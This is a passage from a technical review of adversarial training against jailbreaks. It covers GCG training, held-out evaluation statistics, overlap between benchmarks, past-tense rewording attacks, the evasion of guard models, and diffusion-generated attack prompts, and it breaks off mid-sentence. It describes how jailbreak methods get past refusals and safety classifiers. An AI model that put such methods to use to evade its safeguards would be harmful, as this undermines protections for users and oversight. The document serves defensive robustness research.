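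Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how the amount of adversarial training a model needs depends on its size. They built classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion, but only up to 7 billion for adversarial training). The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations.

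Their main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to the text, here ten of them, and repeatedly replaces one token at a time, using gradients to choose promising replacements. Each classifier first trained for three epochs on 20,000 unmodified examples. Adversarial training then proceeded in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
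2. Draw up to 800 attacked examples from the pool, and fill the training set up to 1,000 with unmodified ones.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples and save a checkpoint.

Once the pool held more than 800 examples, sampling favoured recent examples and those with a high loss. The attack grew stronger during training, from 8 GCG steps at the start to 64 at the end. The smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to even out the computation across model sizes.

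On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. These rates were measured on 500 validation examples, so they reflect robustness on new texts. The models also remained robust to a GCG attack with 128 steps, twice as many as in training. Accuracy on unmodified texts usually stayed the same or improved.

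Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given attack success rate. They still needed more computation, because the computation per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and the largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many as the smallest. Much of the reduction in examples seems to come from larger models being more robust before adversarial training. Where they had this advantage, they kept it but didn't extend it, and attack success fell at a similar rate for all sizes.

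For any one model, doubling the computation used for adversarial training did not offset a doubling of the attacker's computation. On the spam task, when adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to maintain a 2% success rate. At a given level of adversarial training, though, larger models took more computation to attack.

Howe and colleagues kept the number of unmodified examples fixed, so their results don't establish how much more data robustness needs than standard accuracy. But the extra requirement looks modest here, since five rounds add only 1,000 attacked examples, compared with the 20,000 used for ordinary fine-tuning. The models had also learned much about language in pretraining, whereas a CIFAR-10 network has to learn about images from its training pictures.

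The steady improvement is not strong evidence against a late decline either, because training used each attacked example only about three or four times on average. The procedure makes 2,800 draws from a pool that grows to 1,000 over 5 rounds, and 46,800 draws from a pool that grows to 12,000 over 60 rounds. On CIFAR-10, limiting training to 28 uses of each generated picture was enough to prevent the decline. A small decline could also go unnoticed, since an attack success rate of 5% on 500 examples has a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

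### Transfer to other attacks

Howe and colleagues also tested the GCG-trained classifiers against other attacks, including BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added string one token at a time without gradients. GCG training made the classifiers more robust to BEAST at every model size, and this robustness continued to improve with more training.

Training on a weak attack, random strings of tokens, was less useful. It reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less than small ones. The team suspects that small models benefit from learning simple signs of an attack, while large ones need harder examples.

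Next, they moved the attack string, which all the training attacks had placed at the end of the text. When GCG inserted it 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task. Small ones improved more slowly during training, and some stopped improving. On the harder task of comparing conversations for harm, the robustness of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights did not transfer to the new position at all. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning, although the team ran this compute-heavy test with only one random seed.

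Every test used new validation texts, and the classifiers remained robust on them as long as the attack string stayed at the end. Moving the same kind of string to the beginning defeated even the largest classifier, so robustness to new texts did not carry over to a new attack position. More rounds of the same training would probably do little to fix this, because they would add texts but no new positions.

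### How many prompts a chat model needs

Chat models produce open-ended answers, so an experiment on data needs can vary the number of harmful requests, the number of ways of phrasing each request, or both. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) varied the number of phrasings. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set and used a diffusion language model to write prompts that would fit a harmful answer to each, a technique called inpainting. They then applied continuous adversarial training to the chat model Llama3-8B and tested it on 100 requests from another benchmark.

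Inpainting attacks succeeded on 54% of the test requests when training used one generated prompt per training request, and on 22% when it used 16. The number of weight updates stayed the same, so the improvement came from more varied prompts, not longer training. Prompt quality also mattered. When the 16 prompts were ones that rarely elicited harmful answers even from the original model, attacks succeeded on 61% of the requests, more than with one effective prompt.

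Hu and colleagues give two reasons why earlier training methods generalize poorly. Small datasets cover little of the variety of language, and robust learning needs many examples, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian data. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues favours the first reason. When they trained a model on the generated prompts without any embedding attack, inpainting succeeded on 23% of test requests, compared with 32% for the main model, which was trained with both. The generated prompts were therefore enough to produce the gain against inpainting, so the curve mostly reflects an ordinary need to cover more phrasings. Training with the embedding attack mattered for other jailbreak attacks.

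They prove that the robust risk on generated prompts is close to the population robust risk if the generator's prompts are distributed much like real ones. But they varied the number of samples from the generator, which doesn't make its prompts more realistic. Taking more samples reduces the error from having only a few, and the theorem doesn't cover that error.

### Chat-model results at the end of training

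A late decline would show up as rising attack success on held-out requests at successive checkpoints of one run. Published experiments on chat models mostly vary other quantities:

- *HarmBench* plots attack success on its R2D2 model against the number of steps the attacker takes. R2D2 itself trained for 500 steps, and the plot shows the finished model.
- Xhonneux and colleagues compare training attacks of different lengths. Training Gemma-2B, a small chat model, against one-step embedding attacks lowered GCG success by 62.5 percentage points, much like training against longer attacks. The same training without attacks lowered it by only 2.5 points.
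- *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) varies the length of the token string added during training. Longer training strings reduce the success of all the attacks it analyses.
- Hu and colleagues vary the number of prompts per request, with the number of weight updates fixed.

These results don't show whether a chat model's robustness declines late in training. They also leave this question open for latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, and for self-play, in which an attacking model learns alongside the defender.

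One reason to expect a decline is that R2D2 draws on a pool of only 180 attack prompts. It updates 8 of them at each step, so each place in the pool comes up about 22 times in 500 steps. A network with 7 billion weights could easily memorize that many requests. But the run is short, and refusal training teaches much the same answer to every harmful request. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting in images to memorized labels, and a model has less to memorize when the labels are all the same. It could instead overfit by learning to refuse prompts that contain strange strings.

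New attacks in each round probably don't prevent memorization on their own. PGD training on images creates a new perturbation every time a picture comes up, but robust overfitting still occurs. BERT, too, stayed robust to new perturbations of its training sentences while its loss on attacked test sentences rose. R2D2 changes its attacks less than either of these methods. It updates each string from its previous version with five GCG steps and resets 20% of the pool every 50 training steps. In image training, robust overfitting disappeared when the pictures were new, which suggests that new requests would help more than new attacks on old ones.

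### A run that would test for late decline

HarmBench contains 400 text requests, so one could train on 200 and hold out the rest, keeping close variants of a request on the same side of the split. Training should last much longer than usual, perhaps 5,000 steps instead of 500, with 20 saved checkpoints. One should then run a new GCG attack of the same strength against every checkpoint on both sets of requests. If attack success falls on the training requests but rises on the held-out ones, the model is robustly overfitting. One should also measure over-refusal, because a model that gradually refuses everything would hide the decline in robustness on held-out requests.

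Three versions with the same number of updates would separate the possible causes:

| Version | Requests | Attacks during training |
|---|---|---|
| A | same 200 throughout | created once |
| B | same 200 throughout | created again each time |
| C | new ones throughout | created again each time |

If A declined but B didn't, that would mean new attacks prevent harmful memorization. If A and B both declined but C didn't, the repeated requests would be the cause. The image results predict the second outcome.

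A decline in robustness would have to be fairly large to be convincing. With 200 held-out requests and an attack success rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 2 percentage points, so a rise of 8 points would stand out from sampling noise but a rise of 2 would not.

The compute required may be one reason such curves are hard to find. *HarmBench* puts one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights at about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Attacking 200 held-out requests at 20 checkpoints would take about 1,300 processor-hours, ten times as many as training R2D2 took. Embedding attacks need much less compute and could be run on every checkpoint, with GCG reserved for a few. Given the BERT results, though, a rise in loss under embedding attacks alone wouldn't establish a decline.

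## What robustness on training prompts can certify

A developer can attack a chat model throughout training until almost none of the attacks work. After release, people will send it requests and use attack methods that were not in its training. Test results are evidence of how the model will handle these only if the test includes requests or attack methods held out of training.

A test can differ from training in the harmful request, its phrasing, the attack method or the strings the attack produces. The strings matter because an attack such as GCG finds different ones for different models. The finished model may resist strings saved during training, which worked against earlier versions of it, but fail against strings found by a new search. Strings made for another model have a similar weakness. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that these transferred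 attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A proper test therefore runs the attack from scratch against the final model.

Phrasing could count as part of the request or part of the attack. *HarmBench* counts distinct underlying behaviours and treats rewording as part of the attack, and the table below does the same.

| | Attack used in training, run afresh | Attack not used in training |
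|---|---|---|
| **Training request** | How well training achieved its own objective | Whether resistance on familiar requests extends to other attacks |
| **New request** | Whether resistance to a familiar attack extends to other requests | Whether the model withstands both changes at once, as it must after release |

The robust generalization gap in image classifiers corresponds to the difference between the two cells in the left column.

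In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran a test that belongs in the lower left cell. They fine-tuned the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on past-tense versions of 50 other requests. With refusals making up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The new requests were reworded in the same way as those in the fine-tuning data, so the test doesn't measure how the model would handle a translated request.

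### The game on the training requests and the game on all requests

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training requests, $A$ the set of attacks used in training, and $a(x)$ the prompt that attack $a$ makes from request $x$. Let $\ell_\theta$ equal 1 if the model with weights $\theta$ gives a harmful answer to a prompt, and 0 if it doesn't. Training tries to minimize

$$\hat V(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{a\in A}\ \ell_\theta(a(x_i)),$$

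while the developer would like to minimize

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ \ell_\theta(a(x))\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests that people actually send. These are the empirical and population robust risks again, and Hu and colleagues write them in the same way for language models that train against embedding attacks.

Suppose training solves the first problem exactly, with 200 requests and a minimum of 2%. Then no choice of attacks from $A$ can break more than 4 of the 200 requests. Those 4 may still fail every time, because the guarantee is about the average. The guarantee also doesn't cover any other request or any attack outside $A$.

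An exact solution can still fail on new harmful requests. In an extreme case, a model could recognize the 200 training requests in every form that $A$ can give them, refuse those, and answer everything else. It would have $\hat V = 0$, making it an exact solution, and a loss on ordinary useful answers wouldn't penalize it either. Its attack success rate on new harmful requests could be close to 100%. Nobody expects real training to produce this model, because refusals do generalize to some extent. But the objective doesn't require that generalization, so it has to come from pretraining and from the way training searches for a solution.

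Reaching an equilibrium, where neither the model nor the attacker can do better by changing strategy alone, doesn't help, because the payoffs still come from the same 200 requests. The guarantee can even be weaker, because the general existence theorem lets each side choose at random among several strategies. If a developer has two models, and each always fails against a different attack, choosing between them at random limits either attack to a 50% success rate. But once the developer releases one of them, an attacker who knows which one it is succeeds every time.

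### What is known about the generalization of games

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) raise the same problem. In a GAN, a generator network produces pictures and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. The generator wins if the discriminator can do no better than guess. Arora, Ge and colleagues asked in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) whether a generator that wins on the training data has learned the true distribution.

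A generator can match its training data without learning the distribution the data came from. One that simply reproduces its training samples matches them perfectly, just as the model that refuses only its 200 training requests succeeds on all of them. For a Gaussian distribution, Arora and colleagues prove that such a generator stays far from the true distribution under two standard measures of distance, even if the number of samples grows as any fixed power of the dimension.

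Arora and colleagues also prove that, for a discriminator with $p$ weights, on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the training and population values of the game within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This can hold for every generator that appears during training, but it only covers differences that such discriminators can detect. They show that a discriminator of this size can't distinguish the true distribution from a list of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ memorized samples.

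In a GAN, real pictures affect the payoff only through the discriminator, so the discriminator's size determines how many samples are enough. But when a chat model is trained to refuse requests, the model itself responds to them and could memorize them, so a similar bound would depend on the model's billions of weights. The bound would also cover only the attacks in the game, however many requests there are.

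Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, studied how the gap depends on the training procedure. They also compared worst-case risk on the training data and in the population, but they took the maximum after averaging over examples. For a chat model, this would mean that the attacker must use one string for every request. If each of two strings breaks a different half of the requests, the success rate is 50% by this measure and 100% when the attacker can choose a string for each request. In *HarmBench*, for example, GCG succeeded on Llama 2 13B Chat 30.0% of the time with a separate string for each request, but 11.3% of the time when one string had to work for several requests.

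Farnia and Ozdaglar bound the gap through algorithmic stability. They consider bounded losses whose inner maximum is well behaved (strongly concave) and learning rates that shrink as $c/t$ at step $t$. After $T$ steps, the bound on the gap is proportional to

$$\frac{T^{\,q/(q+1)}}{n}, \qquad q = \begin{cases}(r+1)\,cs & \text{if both players update together,}\\ (\kappa/2+1)\,cs & \text{if the attacker solves its problem fully each time.}\end{cases}$$

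Here $s$ is the upper limit on how fast the gradients change, $r^2$ is the ratio of the attacker's learning rate to the model's, and $\kappa$ is large when the attacker's gradient changes much more slowly than $s$ in some directions. With $cs = 0.1$, $r = 1$ and $\kappa = 38$, training for ten times as many steps multiplies the bound by 1.5 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second.

Their GAN experiments also support this. On CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, training and test risk stayed close when both networks updated together. When the maximizing network took 100 steps for each step of the other, a considerable gap appeared after 30,000 iterations and grew until about 60,000. The maximizing network also had a learning rate five times as high in that run, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the gap.

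So solving the training game more exactly is not, by itself, evidence that the solution will generalize. This doesn't justify training against weak attacks, which can cause catastrophic overfitting.

### What a held-out test can establish

A held-out test gets around the problem of memorization because the finished model doesn't depend on the test requests. Suppose a developer draws 100 requests independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and the attack fails on all of them. If the true attack success rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% at

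$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3.0\%.$$

If a model fails on none of 100 independently drawn prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$. If the 50 test requests in the past-tense experiment were independent draws, the upper bound for its 0% result would be 5.8%.

The bound applies to the attack exactly as tested, including the number of attempts. If each of the 100 requests got one attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts could still succeed up to 45% of the time.

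The bound also assumes that the judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful, makes no mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. Llama-3-70B missed 5.5% of the successful jailbreaks, while Llama Guard missed 60.9%. At those rates, if the judge recorded no successes on 100 requests, the upper bound on the true success rate would be 3.1% with Llama-3-70B and 7.5% with Llama Guard.

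Choosing among checkpoints weakens the result further. With image classifiers, selecting a checkpoint on 1,000 validation pictures cost Rice and colleagues very little, but tests of chat models often use only 100 requests. For one checkpoint and $n$ requests, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is wrong by more than $t$ to $2e^{-2nt^2}$. For $K$ checkpoints, the chance that any of them is wrong by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this to 5% gives a margin of

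$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 checkpoints and 100 requests, the margin is about 23 percentage points. With 10,000 requests, it is about 2.3.

This formula holds however the developer picks the checkpoint, but it is often too pessimistic because checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes and Hoeffding's inequality is loose when the rates are close to zero. If no attack succeeds against the chosen checkpoint on 100 requests, a direct calculation that allows for the choice among 1,000 checkpoints gives an upper bound of 9.4%.

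It is better to select the checkpoint on one set of requests and test it on another, which brings the bound back to 3% for 100 new requests. *HarmBench* provides a split for this purpose, with 80 text requests for validation and 320 for testing. If the 320 test requests were independent and no attack succeeded on any of them, the upper bound would be 0.9%. The benchmark also has separate judges for development and testing, since a developer who tunes against the final judge may select for harmful answers that it misses.

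The same formula shows why success on the training requests certifies so little. Training chooses among all possible settings of the weights. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the formula requires about 4 trillion training requests for a margin of 10 points. Real networks often generalize from far fewer examples, but this kind of bound can't confirm that they have.

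### Near-duplicates and changes after the test

All these figures assume independent requests. If a test set of 100 consists of 20 requests in five near-identical versions each, and the versions always succeed or fail together, it contains only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound after no successes is 14% instead of 3%.

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, contains many near-duplicates. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, several dozen of its requests amount to asking how to build a bomb. *HarmBench* counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, after manual and automated checks. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored the similarity of every pair of requests and found that over 45% of the requests were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample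 of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The table gives the upper bound after no successes for a model fixed in advance, and the Hoeffding margin for the best of 1,000 checkpoints.

| Independent requests | Upper bound after no successes | Margin for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (distinct behaviours in AdvBench) | 5.0% | 30 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 23 points |
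| 520 (all of AdvBench, if independent) | 0.6% | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.3 points |

Treating AdvBench as 520 independent requests therefore makes the upper bound look almost nine times as tight as it should. Even counting 58 independent requests is generous, because people chose these behaviours rather than sampling them at random from what users ask.

Duplicates are a bigger problem when they fall on both sides of the split. AdvBench has about nine requests per distinct behaviour. If every behaviour had exactly nine and a developer split the set in half at random, a given test request would have a 1 in 256 chance of having no counterpart in the training half. Only about one of the 260 test requests would cover a behaviour absent from training. A low attack success rate on the rest would mostly measure resistance to reworded training requests. Developers can avoid this by grouping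 requests by meaning and assigning each whole group to one side.

Testing more requests doesn't help if the mix of requests changes after the test. Suppose the true rate is 3% on the kinds of request tested, but 10% of the requests people send are of other kinds, for which the rate is unknown. The overall rate could then be as high as 12.7%. Hu and colleagues' theorem for generated prompts includes a similar allowance for the difference between generated and real prompts.

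The old test gives no upper bound on a new attack's success rate. For example, on the 400 text requests in *HarmBench*, GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time against R2D2, the model trained against GCG. PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 48.0% and 60.8% of the time. Testing GCG on 10,000 requests would have measured its success rate more precisely, but it wouldn't have revealed the other two rates.

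### How far the common benchmarks overlap

Training on one benchmark and testing on another does not guarantee that the test requests are new, because the three most common benchmarks, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are not independent. HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which make up half of its text requests, are modeled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from the competition or HarmBench. Chao and colleagues wrote the other 55.

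HarmBench is much less repetitive than AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter count 16% of its requests as duplicates at the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size. HarmBench's behaviours may still all be distinct, as claimed, because requests for the lyrics of two different songs can have almost the same wording. HarmBench's rules forbid developers to tune on its test requests or on others with the same meaning. This excludes some AdvBench requests from training, so a developer would have to compare the two sets by meaning before using both.

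Hu and colleagues trained on HarmBench requests and tested on JailbreakBench. Up to 27 of the test requests could also be in HarmBench, and some of the 18 from AdvBench could closely resemble HarmBench requests. The overlap with their training requests may be much smaller, because they trained on only 100 requests and some of the 27 come from the competition rather than HarmBench.

If all 45 borrowed requests had counterparts in training, they could greatly lower the reported attack success rate. An attack that succeeded on 20% of the 55 original requests and on none of the others would have a reported rate of 11%. JailbreakBench records the source of every request, so researchers can report results on the 55 separately without further testing. If the 55 were independent draws, no successes on them would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.3% on the attack's success rate.

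## 2024 to 2026: new harmful requests and new phrasings

A test can be too easy even when none of its requests appear in training, if their wording resembles that of the training requests. Experiments since 2024 suggest that refusal generalizes fairly well to new requests but much less well to new wordings of the same request.

### Past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested new phrasings of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each request into a question about the past and tried 20 versions per request on eight chat models. They counted the attack as successful on a request if a judge found at least one answer harmful.

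One of the eight models was R2D2, which had been adversarially trained against GCG. It gave harmful answers to 23% of the direct requests, 98% of the past-tense ones and 94% of the future-tense ones. In *HarmBench*, GCG had succeeded against R2D2 on only 5.5% of requests.

The 98% is probably somewhat too high, because a lenient judge has 20 chances per request to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly called 5% of harmless answers harmful would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers for 64% of requests. The 98% was measured with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the rate rose from 21% to 56%, and with a simple rule-based judge it rose from 34% to 79%. The increase is large under all three. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version raised success from 1% to 57%, so repeated attempts don't explain the increase either. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are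 weak evidence about current ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests lie outside the distribution of the refusal data. They point out that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, and suggest that a model represents translations of a request similarly but different tenses differently. They didn't test this on the models' internal activations. Hu and colleagues also cite translation into languages with little training data as another simple way to get past refusals, so the contrast between languages and tenses is weaker than this explanation implies.

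Other abilities seem to depend less on surface form. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) changed the form of inputs while preserving their meaning. Once Gemini 3 Flash had adapted to the change, it lost at most 7.3 points on three task benchmarks, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

### Fifty requests are enough to learn a phrasing

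The fine-tuning experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo tested the opposite case, in which the phrasing was familiar but the 50 requests were new. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the 394 past-tense training prompts fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in training data | Ordinary conversations, about | Attack success on new requests | Over-refusal |
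|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Before fine-tuning, the model refused all of the direct requests but answered most of them when they were phrased in the past tense, so refusal hadn't carried over from one phrasing to another. After fine-tuning, the refusal of past-tense questions carried over from 50 requests to 50 others from the same benchmark.

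The 0% may only show that the model learned to refuse questions about how people did things in the past, whether or not they are harmful. The over-refusal results don't separate out harmless past-tense questions, so they can't rule this out. An experiment with a different kind of safeguard suggests this worry is reasonable.

### Training on several wordings of each request

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, studied guards, which are separate models that read a request and flag it if it looks harmful. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that stated the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. The chat model Gemma-4-31B had eight tries at each version and answered at least once for 340 of the indirect ones, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

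The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each. Because an indirect request might simply be a milder one, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 86% of the 344 requests.

Karne then fine-tuned a guard called Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The second column below covers the 105 test requests whose indirect version Gemma-4-31B answered.

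| Fine-tuning data | Held-out harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Original wording only | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Three wordings of harmful requests | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Three wordings of harmful and harmless requests | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |

The original-wording run repeated its requests to make up the same number of training examples, so the rise from 42% to 98% comes from variety in the wording. The third row also shows the shortcut. The guard's training data contained indirect wording only in harmful requests, and the guard began to flag indirect wording in general. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed nearly all of these false alarms. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the equivalent would be to add harmless past-tense questions to the fine-tuning data, which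 might prevent more false alarms than adding thousands of unrelated conversations.

The 98% and 89% are again results for new requests in familiar wordings. The last column is closer to a test of new wordings, because those benchmarks include requests in styles that Karne didn't train on. The guard caught 8% of requests that used persuasive arguments when it had no fine-tuning, and 36% with the last recipe. So training on several wordings helps somewhat with wordings outside the training set, though most of the persuasive requests still got through. It's unclear whether a chat model would learn the same way from the same data, since a guard only has to label a request.

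### Coverage error and attack-search error

Hu and colleagues see the past-tense failure as a case of poor robust generalization, which Schmidt and colleagues studied in 2018. They separate two problems in adversarial training. The training prompts may cover too little of the language people use, and the attack used in training may fail to find the worst change to each prompt.

In the notation for robust risk, let $\widehat{R}_n$ be the loss that the training attack actually reaches on the training prompts. Then

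$$\widetilde{R}-\widehat{R}_n = \underbrace{(\widetilde{R}-\widetilde{R}_n)}_{\text{coverage}} + \underbrace{(\widetilde{R}_n-\widehat{R}_n)}_{\text{attack search}}.$$

Suppose the training attack succeeds on 4% of the training prompts, while the best possible attack would succeed on 10% of them and on 40% of new prompts. The model's true failure rate on new prompts is then 36 percentage points higher than the rate measured in training. The weak attack accounts for 6 of those points and poor coverage for the other 30. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked on the weak attack and neglected coverage.

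This way of counting treats a past-tense request as a new prompt, whereas *HarmBench* treats rewording as part of the attack. The same failure is therefore poor generalization to new prompts under the first definition and a failure against a held-out attack under the second, and the experiments don't show which definition is better.

Despite the shared vocabulary, this problem differs from the small-sample problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied. Their theorem assumes that training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test examples, so drawing more of them eventually solves the problem. But people write benchmark requests mostly in a similar style, which skews the sample, and a thousand more requests in that style would add hardly any past-tense questions.

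The theorem also compares the data needed with and without an attack. The closest comparison in Hu and colleagues' results is for Llama3-8B after ordinary continuous adversarial training. The model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts at each unmodified test request, yet one attack succeeded on 88% of the same requests. This fits the claim, but they report attack success only on test requests. If that attack also succeeds on about 88% of the training requests, the model has no generalization gap between requests and never learned to resist the attack.

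### Prompts written by a diffusion language model

Hu and colleagues generated their training prompts with a diffusion language model because it can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including the prompt before a given answer. An ordinary language model only predicts an answer from a prompt.

They used the model LLaDA-8B to write 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 *HarmBench* requests. For each request, they kept the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to train, then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts. The generated prompts were much more varied than those from GCG or random typographical changes, and transferred far better to models other than the one first attacked. This transfer is some evidence that the prompts exploit something common to language models rather than a quirk of one network.

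The table gives results, in percent, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. "Any attack" is the share of requests broken by at least one of five attacks: generated prompts, GCG, PAIR, random typographical changes and repeated sampling of the unmodified request. The last column is the share of prompts answered on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

| Model | Training | Generated prompts | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
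|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 98 | 30 | 100 | 66.0 |
| | Continuous adversarial training | 88 | 13 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | *MixAT* | 77 | 3 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | With generated prompts | 32 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 99 | 45 | 100 | 74.8 |
| | Continuous adversarial training | 92 | 14 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | *MixAT* | 75 | 2 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | With generated prompts | 14 | 0 | 18 | 46.4 |

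The worst-case rate falls from 88% to 36% on Llama3-8B and from 93% to 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. These improvements are large, but it is harder to say what exactly has improved.

### How much of the gain is on a familiar attack

Nearly all of the worst-case attack success against the earlier methods comes from generated prompts. Hu and colleagues made the fixed set of 1,024 test prompts for this attack with the same method as their training prompts. Their own model has therefore trained on the attack and only the requests are new to it, while both are new to the other models.

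The published rates give rough bounds on the share of requests that at least one of the other four attacks would still break without this one. That share is no lower than the highest of their four rates and no higher than the sum.

| Model | Continuous adversarial training | *MixAT* | With generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 13–17% | 4–10% | 8–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14–34% | 5–7% | 5–8% |

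On Llama3-8B, the generated prompts may have brought no improvement against the other four attacks combined. On Qwen2.5-14B, the run with generated prompts improved on continuous adversarial training by at least 6 points. But the listed settings show that this run used 40 steps for its embedding attack and the baseline used 20, so a stronger training attack could explain the difference. On both models, *MixAT* does about as well as the new method once generated prompts are left out.

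Hu and colleagues motivate the paper with past-tense and translated requests but test neither. The closest test is PAIR, an attack that rewords requests in readable text. Its success rate fell from 13% to 8% on Llama3-8B, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 14% to 0%, which is unlikely to be chance but has the same confound of a longer training attack. Running the past-tense rewordings against the released models would take little compute. If broader coverage works as Hu and colleagues say, the model trained on generated prompts should resist these rewordings clearly better than the baseline.

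The experiments support the idea that coverage and attack search both matter. Llama3-8B had a worst-case rate of 88% whether it was trained with generated prompts alone or with the embedding attack alone. Random typographical changes broke the model trained with generated prompts, while generated prompts broke the one trained with the embedding attack. Training with both lowered the rate to 36%.

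### The cost in refused harmless requests

Llama3-8B answered 165 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts before training. Continuous adversarial training, the baseline, reduced this to 116, and so did training with generated prompts. Hu and colleagues also varied the training settings on Llama3-8B and found that their method resisted generated prompts better than the earlier methods did when they answered similar shares of harmless requests.

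The number of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-14B answered fell from 187 to 136 with continuous adversarial training and to 116 with generated prompts. Some of the drop in attack success from 93% to 18% could therefore come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. That can't explain most of the drop, because the *MixAT* version answers even fewer harmless prompts, 97, and attacks still succeed on 75% of the harmful requests.

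Over-refusal also helps explain why success rates differ between two experiments that seem to use the same attack and the same amount of data. With 16 prompts per request, generated prompts succeed on 32% of test requests in the main comparison and on 22% in the experiment that varies the number of prompts. The models in the second experiment answered about 40% of the harmless prompts, compared with 46% in the main comparison.

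### From one prompt per request to sixteen

In that second experiment, attack success fell from 54% to 22% while the share of harmless requests answered hardly changed, so the models trained on more prompts weren't just refusing more requests of every kind.

Hu and colleagues attribute the curve to better coverage, but repetition may also have contributed. They kept the number of weight updates the same, so a run with one prompt per request has to use each prompt 16 times as often as the main run. That would be about 96 times, compared with six in the main run's six epochs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell late in training when each generated image was used 70 times or more, but not when each was used 28 times or fewer. The one-prompt model might therefore have been more robust early in its run than at the end. Measuring attack success at its earlier checkpoints would test this and provide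 rare evidence on whether robust overfitting occurs in chat models.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem of Hu and colleagues compares the population robust risk $\widetilde{R}$, over real prompts that lead to harmful answers, with $\widetilde{R}_{\text{gen}}$, the same risk over every prompt that the generator could write for those answers. If the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and

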